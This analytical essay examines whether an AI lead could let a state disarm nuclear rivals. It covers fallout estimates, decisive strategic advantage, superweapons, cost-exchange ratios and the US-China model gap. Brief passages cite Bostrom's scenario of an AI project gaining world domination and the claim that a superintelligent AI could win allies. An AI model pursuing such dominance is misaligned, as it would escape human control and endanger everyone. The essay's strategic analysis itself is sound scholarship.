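An imperfect strike can also bring about the attack it was meant to limit. Glaser and Fetter point out that a rival that had planned to use one or two weapons as a warning, or not to attack at all, might fire everything it had left. Damage limitation is therefore a poor argument for a preventive strike, because a leader who is not yet facing an attack can still avoid the war.

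### The costs of a successful strike

Even if the victim never fired back, a disarming strike could kill millions. *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks* (Philippe and Stepanov, 2023) simulates an American attack on China's three new silo fields for each day of 2021, using recorded weather. It assumes 270 silos, each hit by two 300-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level. Most of the radioactive dust would rise 8 to 15 kilometres, where strong winds usually blow towards eastern China.

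| Deaths from radiation sickness | Average day | Worst day |
|---|---|---|
| China, with people sheltering | 4.6 million | 13.9 million |
| China, without shelter | 17.9 million | 46.6 million |
| North Korea, with people sheltering | 7,300 | 427,000 |
| South Korea, with people sheltering | 6,000 | 230,000 |
| Japan, with people sheltering | 1,600 | 178,000 |

About 70 per cent of the deaths would come from attacks on the Ordos field, some 700 kilometres west of Beijing. In an unfavourable wind, fallout could kill about half of the capital's 21 million people, even if they had warning to take shelter. An attacker could wait for better winds, but it would also need suitable weather for its sensors and the submarines in favourable positions on the same day.

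These estimates could be too high or too low. Philippe and Stepanov calculate that warheads exploding above the ground, as those with the newer American fuses can, would produce about half the fallout on average. Smaller warheads would also produce less, but the United States has too few of them for an attack this size. Even with the newer fuses, the second warhead at each silo might have to explode on the ground, because the first could change the shape of the terrain. The simulation left out later cancers, contaminated food and water, and every target outside the three fields.

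The effect on climate would depend on how much soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. There it would block sunlight and damage harvests for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in Nature Food in 2022 that the famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cool the planet much.

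Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists are still divided. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested, finds that the greatest uncertainties are how much would burn, how much smoke the fires would produce, and how societies would respond to the effects. The uncertainty grows with each step from explosion to famine. The National Academies recommend that American agencies support systematic comparisons of the models.

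A strike confined to silos in the desert would burn relatively little. But submarine bases, airfields and command posts are often near towns, and retaliation against cities would cause the fires that worry climate scientists most. A failed strike could therefore damage the climate and the attacker's own harvests far more than a successful one.

A first strike would also break the nuclear taboo, the widespread belief that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable, which has strengthened with each decade since 1945. Glaser and Fetter think the long-term effect would depend on the outcome. Enormous destruction might strengthen the taboo and even lead to serious efforts to ban nuclear weapons, as happened with chemical weapons. An effective attack with few civilian deaths would weaken it by making nuclear weapons seem more like ordinary ones. Other governments might forgive a strike on an enemy that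 was certainly about to launch, but a preventive strike would not have that excuse. If it succeeded, it would show every other nuclear power that striking first can benefit the attacker.

Even if a strike destroyed the missiles and command posts, some warheads would survive in depots or damaged tunnels. The defeated government might lose control of them or deliver them by truck or ship. Glaser and Fetter, considering small nuclear states, conclude that a thorough campaign would probably require invading and occupying the country to secure its remaining weapons. It is hard to imagine an attacker occupying China or Russia.

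After a US strike on China, the other nuclear powers would still be armed, and Russia might mistake missiles flying over it towards China for an attack on itself. Philippe and Stepanov note that missiles from a submarine in the Arabian Sea could reach the Chinese silo fields without crossing Russia, but the strike would need land-based missiles as well. An article in War on the Rocks counts a group of nuclear rivals as stable if each would still have enough warheads after an exchange of counterforce strikes to do unacceptable damage to the others. Hitting China's silos and slow-moving mobile launchers would leave the United States with between 156 and 420 warheads on ballistic missiles. That would meet the article's condition, because those warheads could still devastate Russian cities, but the United States would have far too few ready to disarm Russia. Russia would have about 1,800 deployed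 warheads and would have just watched the United States attack another nuclear power without warning.

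## How might AI give one state a decisive advantage?

A state that disarmed China would still face Russia, so even a perfect strike on one rival might not give it a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. Whoever held them could set up a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order that can prevent any challenge to itself. Bostrom mainly meant an AI system or the project that built it, but writers on nuclear deterrence usually mean a state.

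This definition doesn't specify how long the domination must last or whether the holder must be willing to use its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines the advantage as the ability to get one's way across all forms of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* (Pimpale) also requires willingness: the holder must be able, and plausibly willing, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance. By this test, an engineered disease that killed 99 per cent of humanity might give a terrorist group a decisive advantage, but not a democracy, which would never use it.

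The longer essay on counterforce sets a lower standard for a decisive strategic advantage. In it, Pimpale requires only that a state be able to destroy every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. That is close to nuclear primacy, which can be temporary. The disarmed states would still have armies, factories and scientists who could build new weapons, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage would also have to be able to deal with those.

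*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) instead uses the term "decisive military advantage" for an advantage over states that lack superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper sets two conditions for gaining this advantage. Superintelligence would have to increase military power extremely quickly or in a single jump, because rivals could match a gradual gain or attack the project before it was finished. It would also have to undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. The paper assumes both conditions, without arguing that either will hold, to show that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous even if its supporters were right about the advantage it would bring.

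*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in many ways but would still have to respect their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it would overturn the nuclear balance and could do as it liked with its rivals.

| Term | What the holder could do | Must it overcome nuclear deterrence? | Must it last? |
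|---|---|---|---|
| Subnuclear dominance | Subdue rivals in conflicts that stay below the nuclear level | No | No |
| Nuclear primacy | Disarm its nuclear rivals, which could not disarm it | Yes | No |
| Decisive military advantage | Dominate the armed forces of states without superintelligence | Yes | Not specified |
| Strategic monopoly | Control what happens to its rivals | Yes | Perhaps indefinitely |
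| Decisive strategic advantage | Dominate the world | Yes, for every rival | Long enough to stop any challenger |

Evidence for one of these advantages is often weak evidence for the next. A cyberweapon that could black out a rival's cities would bring a state close to subnuclear dominance, but the rival's submarines could still launch nuclear missiles.

### The steps of the argument

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by people who expect the first state with sufficiently advanced AI to dominate the rest. Their reasoning has four steps, each with less evidence than the one before.

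| Step | Best evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | AI agents write most of the code at the leading AI companies | Partly observed |
| A small lead grows | The feedback has begun, but nobody has seen it produce a runaway lead | Extrapolated |
| Automated research and production yield new weapons and sensors | AI does well in software and mathematics, but has a much shorter record in hardware | Extrapolated for design, conjectured for mass production |
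| The new systems defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent | Models of separate parts of an attack | Conjectured |

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that coding agents are arguably an early stage of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half forecast at least an even chance that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast.

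Amadori and colleagues describe the belief that once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time". Faster progress alone does not guarantee this. If the follower goes through the same stages seven months later, the lead stays at seven months, but the leader makes more progress in that time than it used to. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed, equivalent to a million researchers. In their more cautious case, this speeds up AI development only tenfold, but a seven-month lead would then equal almost six years of progress at the old pace.

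The lead would lengthen only if the follower went through the same stages more slowly, perhaps because it had fewer chips. Stolen secrets would shorten the lead. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point at which an AI system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than the outside world does. *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage, points out that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from elsewhere, so rivals are probably improving about as quickly.

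Much of that discussion was about whether a small group could take over the world. A team with a budget of $1 billion might need to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that even this would give it only a modest share of world output. He thought a decisive advantage was plausible if capabilities changed very fast, especially if the change surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The United States would start from a much stronger position, since it already produces about a quarter of the world's output and has the armed forces to use a new weapon. The second step is therefore easier for a state than for Bostrom's original project, but the fourth is not, because a state's rivals have nuclear weapons whether or not they have good AI.

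*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes three ways a state leading in AI could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. It could destroy the rival's nuclear weapons or command system, defend itself against retaliation, or advance in such small stages that the rival never found a good moment to start a nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions what a decisive advantage would look like and what level of AI it would require.

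### How long a lead would be enough?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known advocate of the view that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists, who would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He thinks a state with a lead of a couple of years could destroy a rival's military power, including its nuclear forces, without suffering significant casualties.

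Aschenbrenner's main comparison is with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. If progress ran ten times as fast, a lead of two or three years would equal one of 20 or 30.

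The comparison works for tank battles, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In the same war, the hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers ended without a single confirmed kill. A lead of 20 to 30 years was enough to rout an army in the desert, but not to hunt down mobile missile launchers, which is the most important task in a disarming strike.

Aschenbrenner goes further, saying that if AI improves explosively, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". This can't rest on the same arithmetic, because at ten times the normal pace a three-month lead would be worth only two and a half years. Making it worth 20 years would take an 80-fold acceleration. He argues instead that a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI far better than any human. Merely having the better system might then be enough, he says, because it could shut down a rival's forces by hacking, run drone swarms that threatened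 every opposing leader with death, or design biological weapons.

Drone attacks, disease and hacking would not need a huge factory, so a few months might be enough to prepare them. But they don't deal with submarines, the part of a nuclear force that is hardest to destroy. A British submarine commander could still open the letter of last resort after drones had killed the government. A disease would take days to work, and the victim could fire during that time. Hacking is the most plausible of the three, but it would have to block every route a launch order could take.

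The advantage Aschenbrenner expects from production would take much longer to build. He thinks automated factories could raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year and turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent, the first is about 1.6 times as large after two years and about ten times as large after ten. Aschenbrenner says the leader's economy would overwhelm the others' "within at most a decade". So industrial superiority is a reason to expect a long lead to bring dominance, but not a lead of a few months.

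He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow things down, but adds that a decisive advantage does not require "godlike advances". That is probably true of conventional war. A decisive advantage against nuclear weapons would not require them either, but several advances would have to arrive together and work the first time.

### Superweapons

Hendrycks and colleagues use the word "superweapon" for a breakthrough that would produce either level of advantage. Their subnuclear examples are a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and new kinds of drones. Their examples of weapons that might undermine mutual assured destruction are sensors that make the oceans transparent, AI that finds every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that leaves the enemy unable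 to strike back. They also include a "fog of war machine" that would confuse an enemy with elaborate deceptions.

The list is useful, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not show that any item on it is feasible. They note elsewhere in the work that President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative spent heavily on missile defence without producing an impermeable shield. Most of the weapons on the list would also not be enough on their own. A state that made the ocean transparent would still face silo-based missiles that could be launched on warning, and a state that mapped every mobile launcher would still face submarines. Only a nearly perfect defence might be enough by itself, and it would have to stop cruise missiles and smuggled bombs too. The deception machine could help the weaker side just as much, since that side could use it to hide its launchers.

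They also compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. Commenters on KatjaGrace's post had argued about the same example in 2014. One pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards conquered an empire without resupply, and that this happened in both Mexico and Peru. Others replied that the Spanish had seized their enemies' leaders, brought diseases to which they were immune, and gained many local allies. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later answered that a superintelligent AI could find allies too. The example is good evidence that a small, better-equipped force can overthrow a much larger state, but poor evidence about deterrence, because the Aztecs had no means of destroying Spanish cities.

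The most original weapon Aschenbrenner describes is a fleet of "millions or billions" of mouse-sized drones that would enter a rival's territory undetected, find its nuclear forces and sabotage them. Today's smallest military drones fly for about half an hour and travel only a few kilometres, so something else would have to carry them most of the way to a silo field deep inside China. Better batteries might partly solve that. Secrecy is a harder problem, because sending more drones makes it more likely that someone will find one. If a million drones each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being caught, there would be a 63 per cent chance that the rival caught at least one, and it might then disperse its forces before the attack.

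As an example of missile defence, Aschenbrenner cites the interception by Israel and its allies of a reported 99 per cent of the about 300 weapons Iran launched in April 2024. More than half were drones and cruise missiles, which are much slower than ballistic missiles, so the rate is a poor guide to how well a defence would work against nuclear retaliation.

### Pimpale's argument from cost

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, makes a case that does not depend on superintelligence. Pimpale assumes that by the mid-2030s AI will be able to do most programming and routine office work, without necessarily being cleverer than people. These systems would work around the clock and share what they know, while people carried out the experiments. AI's programming ability has improved faster than Pimpale forecast. Pimpale expected AI to manage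 programming tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the best models often completed tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

AI short of superintelligence might be enough for Pimpale's attack because it uses technologies that engineers already understand, such as radar satellites, underwater drones and orbiting interceptors. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that these systems have not threatened deterrence because they cost too much at the necessary scale. Aschenbrenner's scenario requires superintelligence because the attacker makes decades of technological progress in a few years. Katzke and Futerman think any decisive advantage requires such a leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Pimpale's argument depends on rivals being unable to afford to keep up.

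The central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so a state that relies on missile defence must spend $10 for every $1 its rival spends on missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles stayed at $1 million, the state would spend 10 cents for every dollar, and its rival could not restore deterrence by building more missiles.

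That is a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts only that AI could cut military costs "by an order of magnitude", or tenfold, which would make the two prices equal. The table compares this example with estimates for real weapons. It uses the American Physical Society's figure of about $20 million for an additional intercontinental missile, and assumes that each missile carries one warhead and no decoys and that the defender fires four interceptors at it.

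| Case | Missile | Interceptor | Interceptors per missile | Defence spending per $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's example before AI | $1 million | $10 million | 1 | $10 |
| Same example, interceptor ten times cheaper | $1 million | $1 million | 1 | $1 |
| Pimpale's example after AI | $1 million | $100,000 | 1 | $0.10 |
| Current American interceptor | $20 million | $70 million | 4 | $14 |
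| Pimpale's forecast price | $20 million | $3 million | 4 | $0.60 |
| Forecast price, ten interceptors sharing a $21 million silo | $20 million | $5.1 million | 4 | $1.02 |
| The same, with the rival's missile also ten times cheaper | $2 million | $5.1 million | 4 | $10.20 |

Even at Pimpale's forecast price, the advantage disappears if the interceptors need silos, which AI would do little to make cheaper. Putting several kill vehicles on each interceptor would improve the ratio, and convincing decoys would worsen it. A state much richer than its rival could accept a ratio above one.

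The most important assumption, in the last row, is that costs fall for only one side. In the longer essay, Pimpale assumes that both the United States and China have brought AI into their defence industries, with one of them well ahead. The follower would then make much of the same saving, perhaps a few months or years later. Russia fits the argument better, because Pimpale expects it to rely on openly available models several years behind the best. The United States might therefore win a spending contest with Russia but not with China, and it would need to disarm both.

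Money also can't satisfy every requirement on the list. Pimpale says all six have held because they were too expensive to meet. Expense may explain the difficulty of watching roads from space, and perhaps of searching an ocean, but it doesn't explain the problem of launch on warning, which depends on how quickly the victim decides, or a leader's doubts about a plan that nobody can test. Cheap satellites would provide more data, but the attacker could not use it to establish that the victim had no weapons in places the attacker hadn't thought to search.

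### Are aerospace costs mostly cognitive labour?

Pimpale's evidence that AI could make weapons much cheaper comes partly from the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, including legal work and sales, takes 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes to production, which includes welding, assembly, materials, components and some engineering.

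If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by half to two-thirds. For a tenfold reduction, the companies would also have to cut production costs by 68 to 80 per cent. A hundredfold reduction would require cuts of about 97 or 98 per cent, leaving very little for metal, propellant and wages. Research also involves more than thinking, since part of its budget pays for propellant, test facilities and hardware, as Pimpale notes.

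Pimpale replies that the price of components also includes a great deal of intellectual work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference is research and testing, spread over a small number of units. This is a good point, and it applies throughout the supply chain. But some of the testing is physical, such as shaking the device or putting it in a vacuum chamber, and would still cost money even with AI.

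The star tracker example also shows that larger orders would cut the price even without AI. A $10 billion development programme adds about $227 million to the cost of each of 44 interceptors, but only $100,000 to each of 100,000. Automating research therefore saves most per weapon when production runs are small, but Pimpale's plan depends on very large ones. At that scale, the state with better factories may gain more than the state with better AI. Pimpale acknowledges that China has the stronger industrial base.

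A second piece of evidence is a 2021 index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues, which estimates how exposed each industry is to AI. Aerospace manufacturing scored 0.519, higher than 70 per cent of industries and about the same as real estate. The score is a relative measure, so it does not mean that AI could do 52 per cent of the work. It also does not show whether AI would replace workers or help them.

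Savings might be larger on military products than on commercial ones, as Pimpale argues, because defence contractors spend so much on documentation and on staff with security clearances. The evidence makes a two- or threefold fall in costs quite believable. A tenfold fall is possible if savings accumulate through the supply chain and production grows enormously, but nothing in the accounts supports a hundredfold fall.

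### Weapons nobody has thought of

Some of the strongest claims about superintelligence rely on inventions that nobody can yet describe. Hendrycks and colleagues end their list of superweapons with "unknown unknowns". Aschenbrenner mentions completely new technologies, such as a way to switch off all of an enemy's nuclear weapons remotely.

Pimpale gives two reasons to expect the first decisive weapon to be one people have already imagined. AI will probably reach the easier technologies first, and those are the ones engineers already expect within 20 to 50 years. A state that found a workable route to dominance would also have reason to take it at once, in case a competitor caught up. Pimpale cites H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* as a precedent, since it described atomic bombs in 1914, about 30 years before anyone built one.

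The history of the atomic bomb also supports the other side. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading physicist, dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard read the remark and worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Wells predicted the energy source correctly but not how the weapon would work, since the bombs in his novel go on exploding for weeks. A military planner who took the book seriously in 1914 would have learned that something terrible was possible, but not how to defend against it.

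This is a good reason not to assume that we know every way of finding submarines. It is also a reason to be less confident about deterrence in 2060 than in 2030, particularly if AI speeds up science. But new weapons wouldn't necessarily favour the attacker, because the same research might produce better decoys, quieter submarines or new ways to deliver a bomb. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The leading state might discover both the weapon and the countermeasure first, but its rival would need only one method of retaliation that still worked.

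Unknown weapons cannot fill a specific gap in a plan of attack. If a leader wanted a 95 per cent chance of success and the known methods gave 60 per cent, a weapon that might be discovered later would not raise that figure on the day of the attack. The weapon would have to exist before the leader's advisers could assess whether it worked against, for example, a submarine under the ice.

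## Could an AI lead outpace the defender's countermeasures?

A new weapon threatens a rival's nuclear deterrent only until the rival finds a countermeasure. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani compare how fast AI progress becomes military capability with how fast the threatened states adapt. If the capability arrives first, those states are vulnerable until they catch up. That could happen because AI improves explosively, or because a government reacts slowly to ordinary progress.

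### When a window opens and closes

Suppose a state starts work in January 2034 on a way to find its rival's mobile launchers. The window opens when the system works and closes when the rival's response is in place, so

length of window = time until the rival notices + time it needs to respond − time the attacker needs to field the system

If the result is negative, no window opens. The dates in the table are imaginary.

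| What the attacker develops | System ready | Rival notices | Rival's response | Response in place | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites | January 2037 | January 2035 | Decoys and netting (6 months) | July 2035 | None |
| Radar satellites | January 2037 | January 2035 | New submarines (7 years) | January 2042 | 5 years |
| Software that analyses existing data | January 2035 | January 2036 | Decoys and netting (6 months) | July 2036 | 18 months |
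| Software that analyses existing data | January 2035 | January 2036 | New submarines (7 years) | January 2043 | 8 years |

In this example, the rival's choice of response matters more than the attacker's speed. Even if AI let the attacker build its satellites in half the time, they would be ready in July 2035, just as the rival deployed its decoys.

Real responses have varied just as much, even within one country. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, notes that the Soviet missile force of 1962 was small and easy to destroy, but that by the end of the decade it roughly matched the American force in numbers and was much better able to survive an attack. American dominance under the sea began to erode only at the very end of the Cold War, perhaps partly because Moscow learned of the problem late. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the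 Soviets around 1967, and historians often credit him with revealing how easily the Americans could follow Soviet submarines. The Soviet Union did not have many of its much quieter submarines until the 1980s. Long adds that researchers still know little about why the Soviet Union competed so much better in missiles than in satellites or submarines, which makes it hard to predict how quickly China or Russia would adapt.

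### How large is the American lead?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the most capable Chinese model it had tested by April, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

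The gap looks smaller on some tests than on others. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index measured it at only 2.7 per cent. The two findings can both be right, because easy tests no longer separate the best models. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 and the American GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one set of competition maths problems, but on a private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, its model seemed only two months behind.

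The same thing happened in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading American models at building web pages and other software that users see. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the best American models in cyber operations, which matter more for an attack on a command system. AI blogger thezvi's *On Kimi K3* judged it at least four months behind overall, and probably six. By late November the gap seemed more likely to widen. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of American limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

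The lead may be larger in the kind of work that produces weapons. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 206 difficult tasks in fields that include chip design, hardware design and materials science. OpenAI's best model scored 19.3 per cent and Anthropic's 16.4. Google's came third among the companies at 10.9, so every Chinese model tested scored lower than that. The low scores also show how much of this work AI still can't do, although safety filters lowered the top two models' scores by blocking some tasks.

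Seven months is a short lead compared with the time it takes to field a weapon. If an American AI designed a new sensor that took three years to deploy, China's AI would reach the same level 29 months before the sensor was ready. China could use that time to work out what such a sensor might detect and how to defeat it. The lead could be decisive only if it grew to several years or if the new capability took only months to field.

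Pimpale expects the lead to grow. The leading companies are close together today partly because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, and governments may stop this once they see AI as a military asset. But Pimpale is very unsure which country will end up ahead, and thinks slower AI progress would favour China because of its industrial strength.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A seven-month lead may matter more than it used to. Since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of model capability has risen by 14 points a year. The rate for models without this ability is six points a year. Seven months of progress therefore adds about eight points at the faster rate and three and a half at the slower one.

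The index has risen fast but steadily, with no sign yet of the acceleration we should see if AI were already driving a runaway loop of self-improvement. The first reasoning model in the series scored about 137. Two years of progress at 14 points a year would bring that to 165, and *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. AI could still be doing more and more of the research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

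AI has produced some enormous advances outside AI research. Generous, Cook and Pruet, who work at or with Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, calculate in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that, at the pace of progress before 2016, predictions of protein structures would not have become as accurate as those of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. They argue that defence planning relies on weapons development and science keeping pace with each other, and that AI will stop them from doing so.

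Protein structure was an unusually good problem for AI because biologists had spent decades measuring structures that the software could learn from. Another of their examples is the nearly 400,000 new stable materials that AI has predicted, which would have taken more than a century to identify at the earlier rate. Laboratories have so far made only a small fraction of these materials, so the example is less impressive as a guide to weapons.

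### From an idea to a fielded force

Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually stop speeding up a weapons programme, because it would be waiting for people to run experiments. This is a case of Amdahl's law, which the engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for computers that split a task among many processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest does not change,

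overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

The table applies the law to an imaginary ten-year programme in which each stage starts when the previous one ends.

| Stage (years) | Without AI | Design 10 times faster | Design 1,000 times faster | Design 10 times faster, tests and production twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and software | 4 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Prototypes and tests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
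| Factories and production | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Training, doctrine and approval | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

Once design is ten times faster, making it another 100 times faster saves less than five months, while doubling the speed of tests and production saves two and a half years. A country with slightly worse AI but much better factories could therefore finish first, which is a serious problem for an American plan to outpace China.

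The stages can overlap. A government in a hurry can build the factory while tests continue, accepting that part of the factory may have to be rebuilt. Good simulations can also replace some tests. Amdahl's law limits how much a state gains from faster design alone, but a state can also reorganise the rest of the work.

Launch capacity is harder to reorganise. In 2024 SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets 134 times, and they carry about 17 tonnes to low orbit when the company recovers the booster. At that rate, putting Pimpale's 100,000 one-tonne interceptors in orbit would take more than 40 years. With a rocket that lifted 100 tonnes and flew every day, it would take less than three years, but by then the first interceptors would be more than halfway through their five-year lives.

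Generous and colleagues explain that AI has its biggest advantage on problems where anyone can test a proposed answer cheaply. In their example, a team of six specialists might spend a million dollars to produce one promising idea for a code-breaking algorithm, whereas AI could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. They think identifying underwater vehicles is a problem of this kind. That seems doubtful for missile submarines, because someone would have to record the rival's boats at sea before software could check its answers against the recordings.

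The armed forces also have to adopt what companies invent. In late 2025 Generous and colleagues wrote that American defence agencies could hardly use the most powerful models for many important purposes, because they lacked the computers and procurement was too slow. They contrasted this with the close ties between AI companies and the military in China. If the American armed forces took a year longer than China's to put each new model to work, a seven-month lead would become a five-month deficit.

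Winter-Levy expects such delays to outlast the technical obstacles. Officers would have to test the new systems, rewrite their doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps, all without provoking the rival into striking first. A president could order them to hurry, but that would leave more undiscovered mistakes in a plan that has to work the first time.

### Are two to five years realistic?

Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI could be ready to disarm its rivals in two to five years. The lower figure conflicts with the essay's estimate of three to five years for missile defence, because the attacker has to wait for its slowest component. If it needed three new systems, and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of being ready within four years, the chance that all three would be ready by then would be only one in eight.

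The table compares the estimate with real programmes. Generous and colleagues give the last two figures.

| Programme | Started | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, the first American submarine-launched ballistic missile | 1956 | First patrol in 1960 | 4 years |
| Minuteman missiles in silos | 1958 | First on alert in 1962, 800 by 1965 | 4 years, then 3 more |
| Starlink communication satellites | 2015 | First large batch in 2019, about 7,000 in orbit by early 2025 | 4 years, then 6 more |
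| Columbia-class missile submarine | Construction in 2020 | First boat due in 2031 | 11 years, not counting most of the design |
| Modest changes to an existing warhead | Varies | Updated warhead | Typically 10 years |

Polaris and Minuteman show that a government can field a revolutionary weapon in under five years, without AI, if it makes the weapon a top national priority. So the upper end of Pimpale's range is believable for a first working version of one system. But the attacker would need several such programmes to succeed together and on a large scale, and Minuteman and Starlink both took years to go from the first units to large numbers. Two years seems possible only for parts of the plan that are mostly software.

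Generous and colleagues cite the slow American timelines as a warning that the United States could not modify its deterrent quickly enough to keep up with new threats. The same delays would slow an attacker that had to build ships, satellites or missiles. They would hurt the defender more than the attacker only if the attacker's new capability was software and the defender's countermeasure was hardware.

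### What the rival can see

Software is also the hardest kind of advance for a rival to notice. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Winter-Levy points out that if AI suddenly made much better use of this data, other states might not know anything had changed. By contrast, rivals can see ocean sensor networks and missile defences being built.

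Secret progress in AI is also limited by the available data. Better software cannot find a submarine that never passed within range of a sensor. Mobile launchers are more exposed because satellites have photographed them for years, in garrison and on exercises.

A defender can also look for its own weaknesses. China could buy commercial satellite images of its missile bases and test how many launchers its best AI could find in them. The test would underestimate what the United States could find, because American software would be several months ahead and would also have secret data. But China would learn which of its crews' habits reveal the launchers, and it would not have to wait for a spy to report an American breakthrough.

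Pimpale thinks that an attacker would have to choose between hiding its preparations and displaying them. Secrecy denies the rival time for countermeasures, but one spy could ruin the plan. Displaying the preparations might persuade the rival to give in without a war, but it also shows the rival what to defeat. The choice is harder than this suggests, because the attacker couldn't hide every part of Pimpale's plan. It could keep its image analysis secret, but not 100,000 interceptors, and a rival that saw the interceptors going up would have good reason to disperse its launchers as well.

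### Can the leader out-iterate cheap countermeasures?

Winter-Levy is confident in deterrence mainly because many countermeasures don't require advanced technology. A state with poor AI can still build decoys, hang netting over roads or drive its launchers faster. Pimpale accepts that preserving the ability to retaliate tends to be easier than preventing retaliation, but expects that better AI would let the state leading in AI defeat countermeasures faster than the defender could find new ones.

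Cheap countermeasures do not guarantee the defender's safety if the attacker can adapt much faster. Suppose the defender takes three months to field a new countermeasure each time the attacker defeats the last one. If the attacker then needs a year to defeat the new one, the defender is vulnerable for three months in every 15, or 20 per cent of the time. If AI cut that year to one month, the defender would be vulnerable for three months in every four, or 75 per cent of the time.

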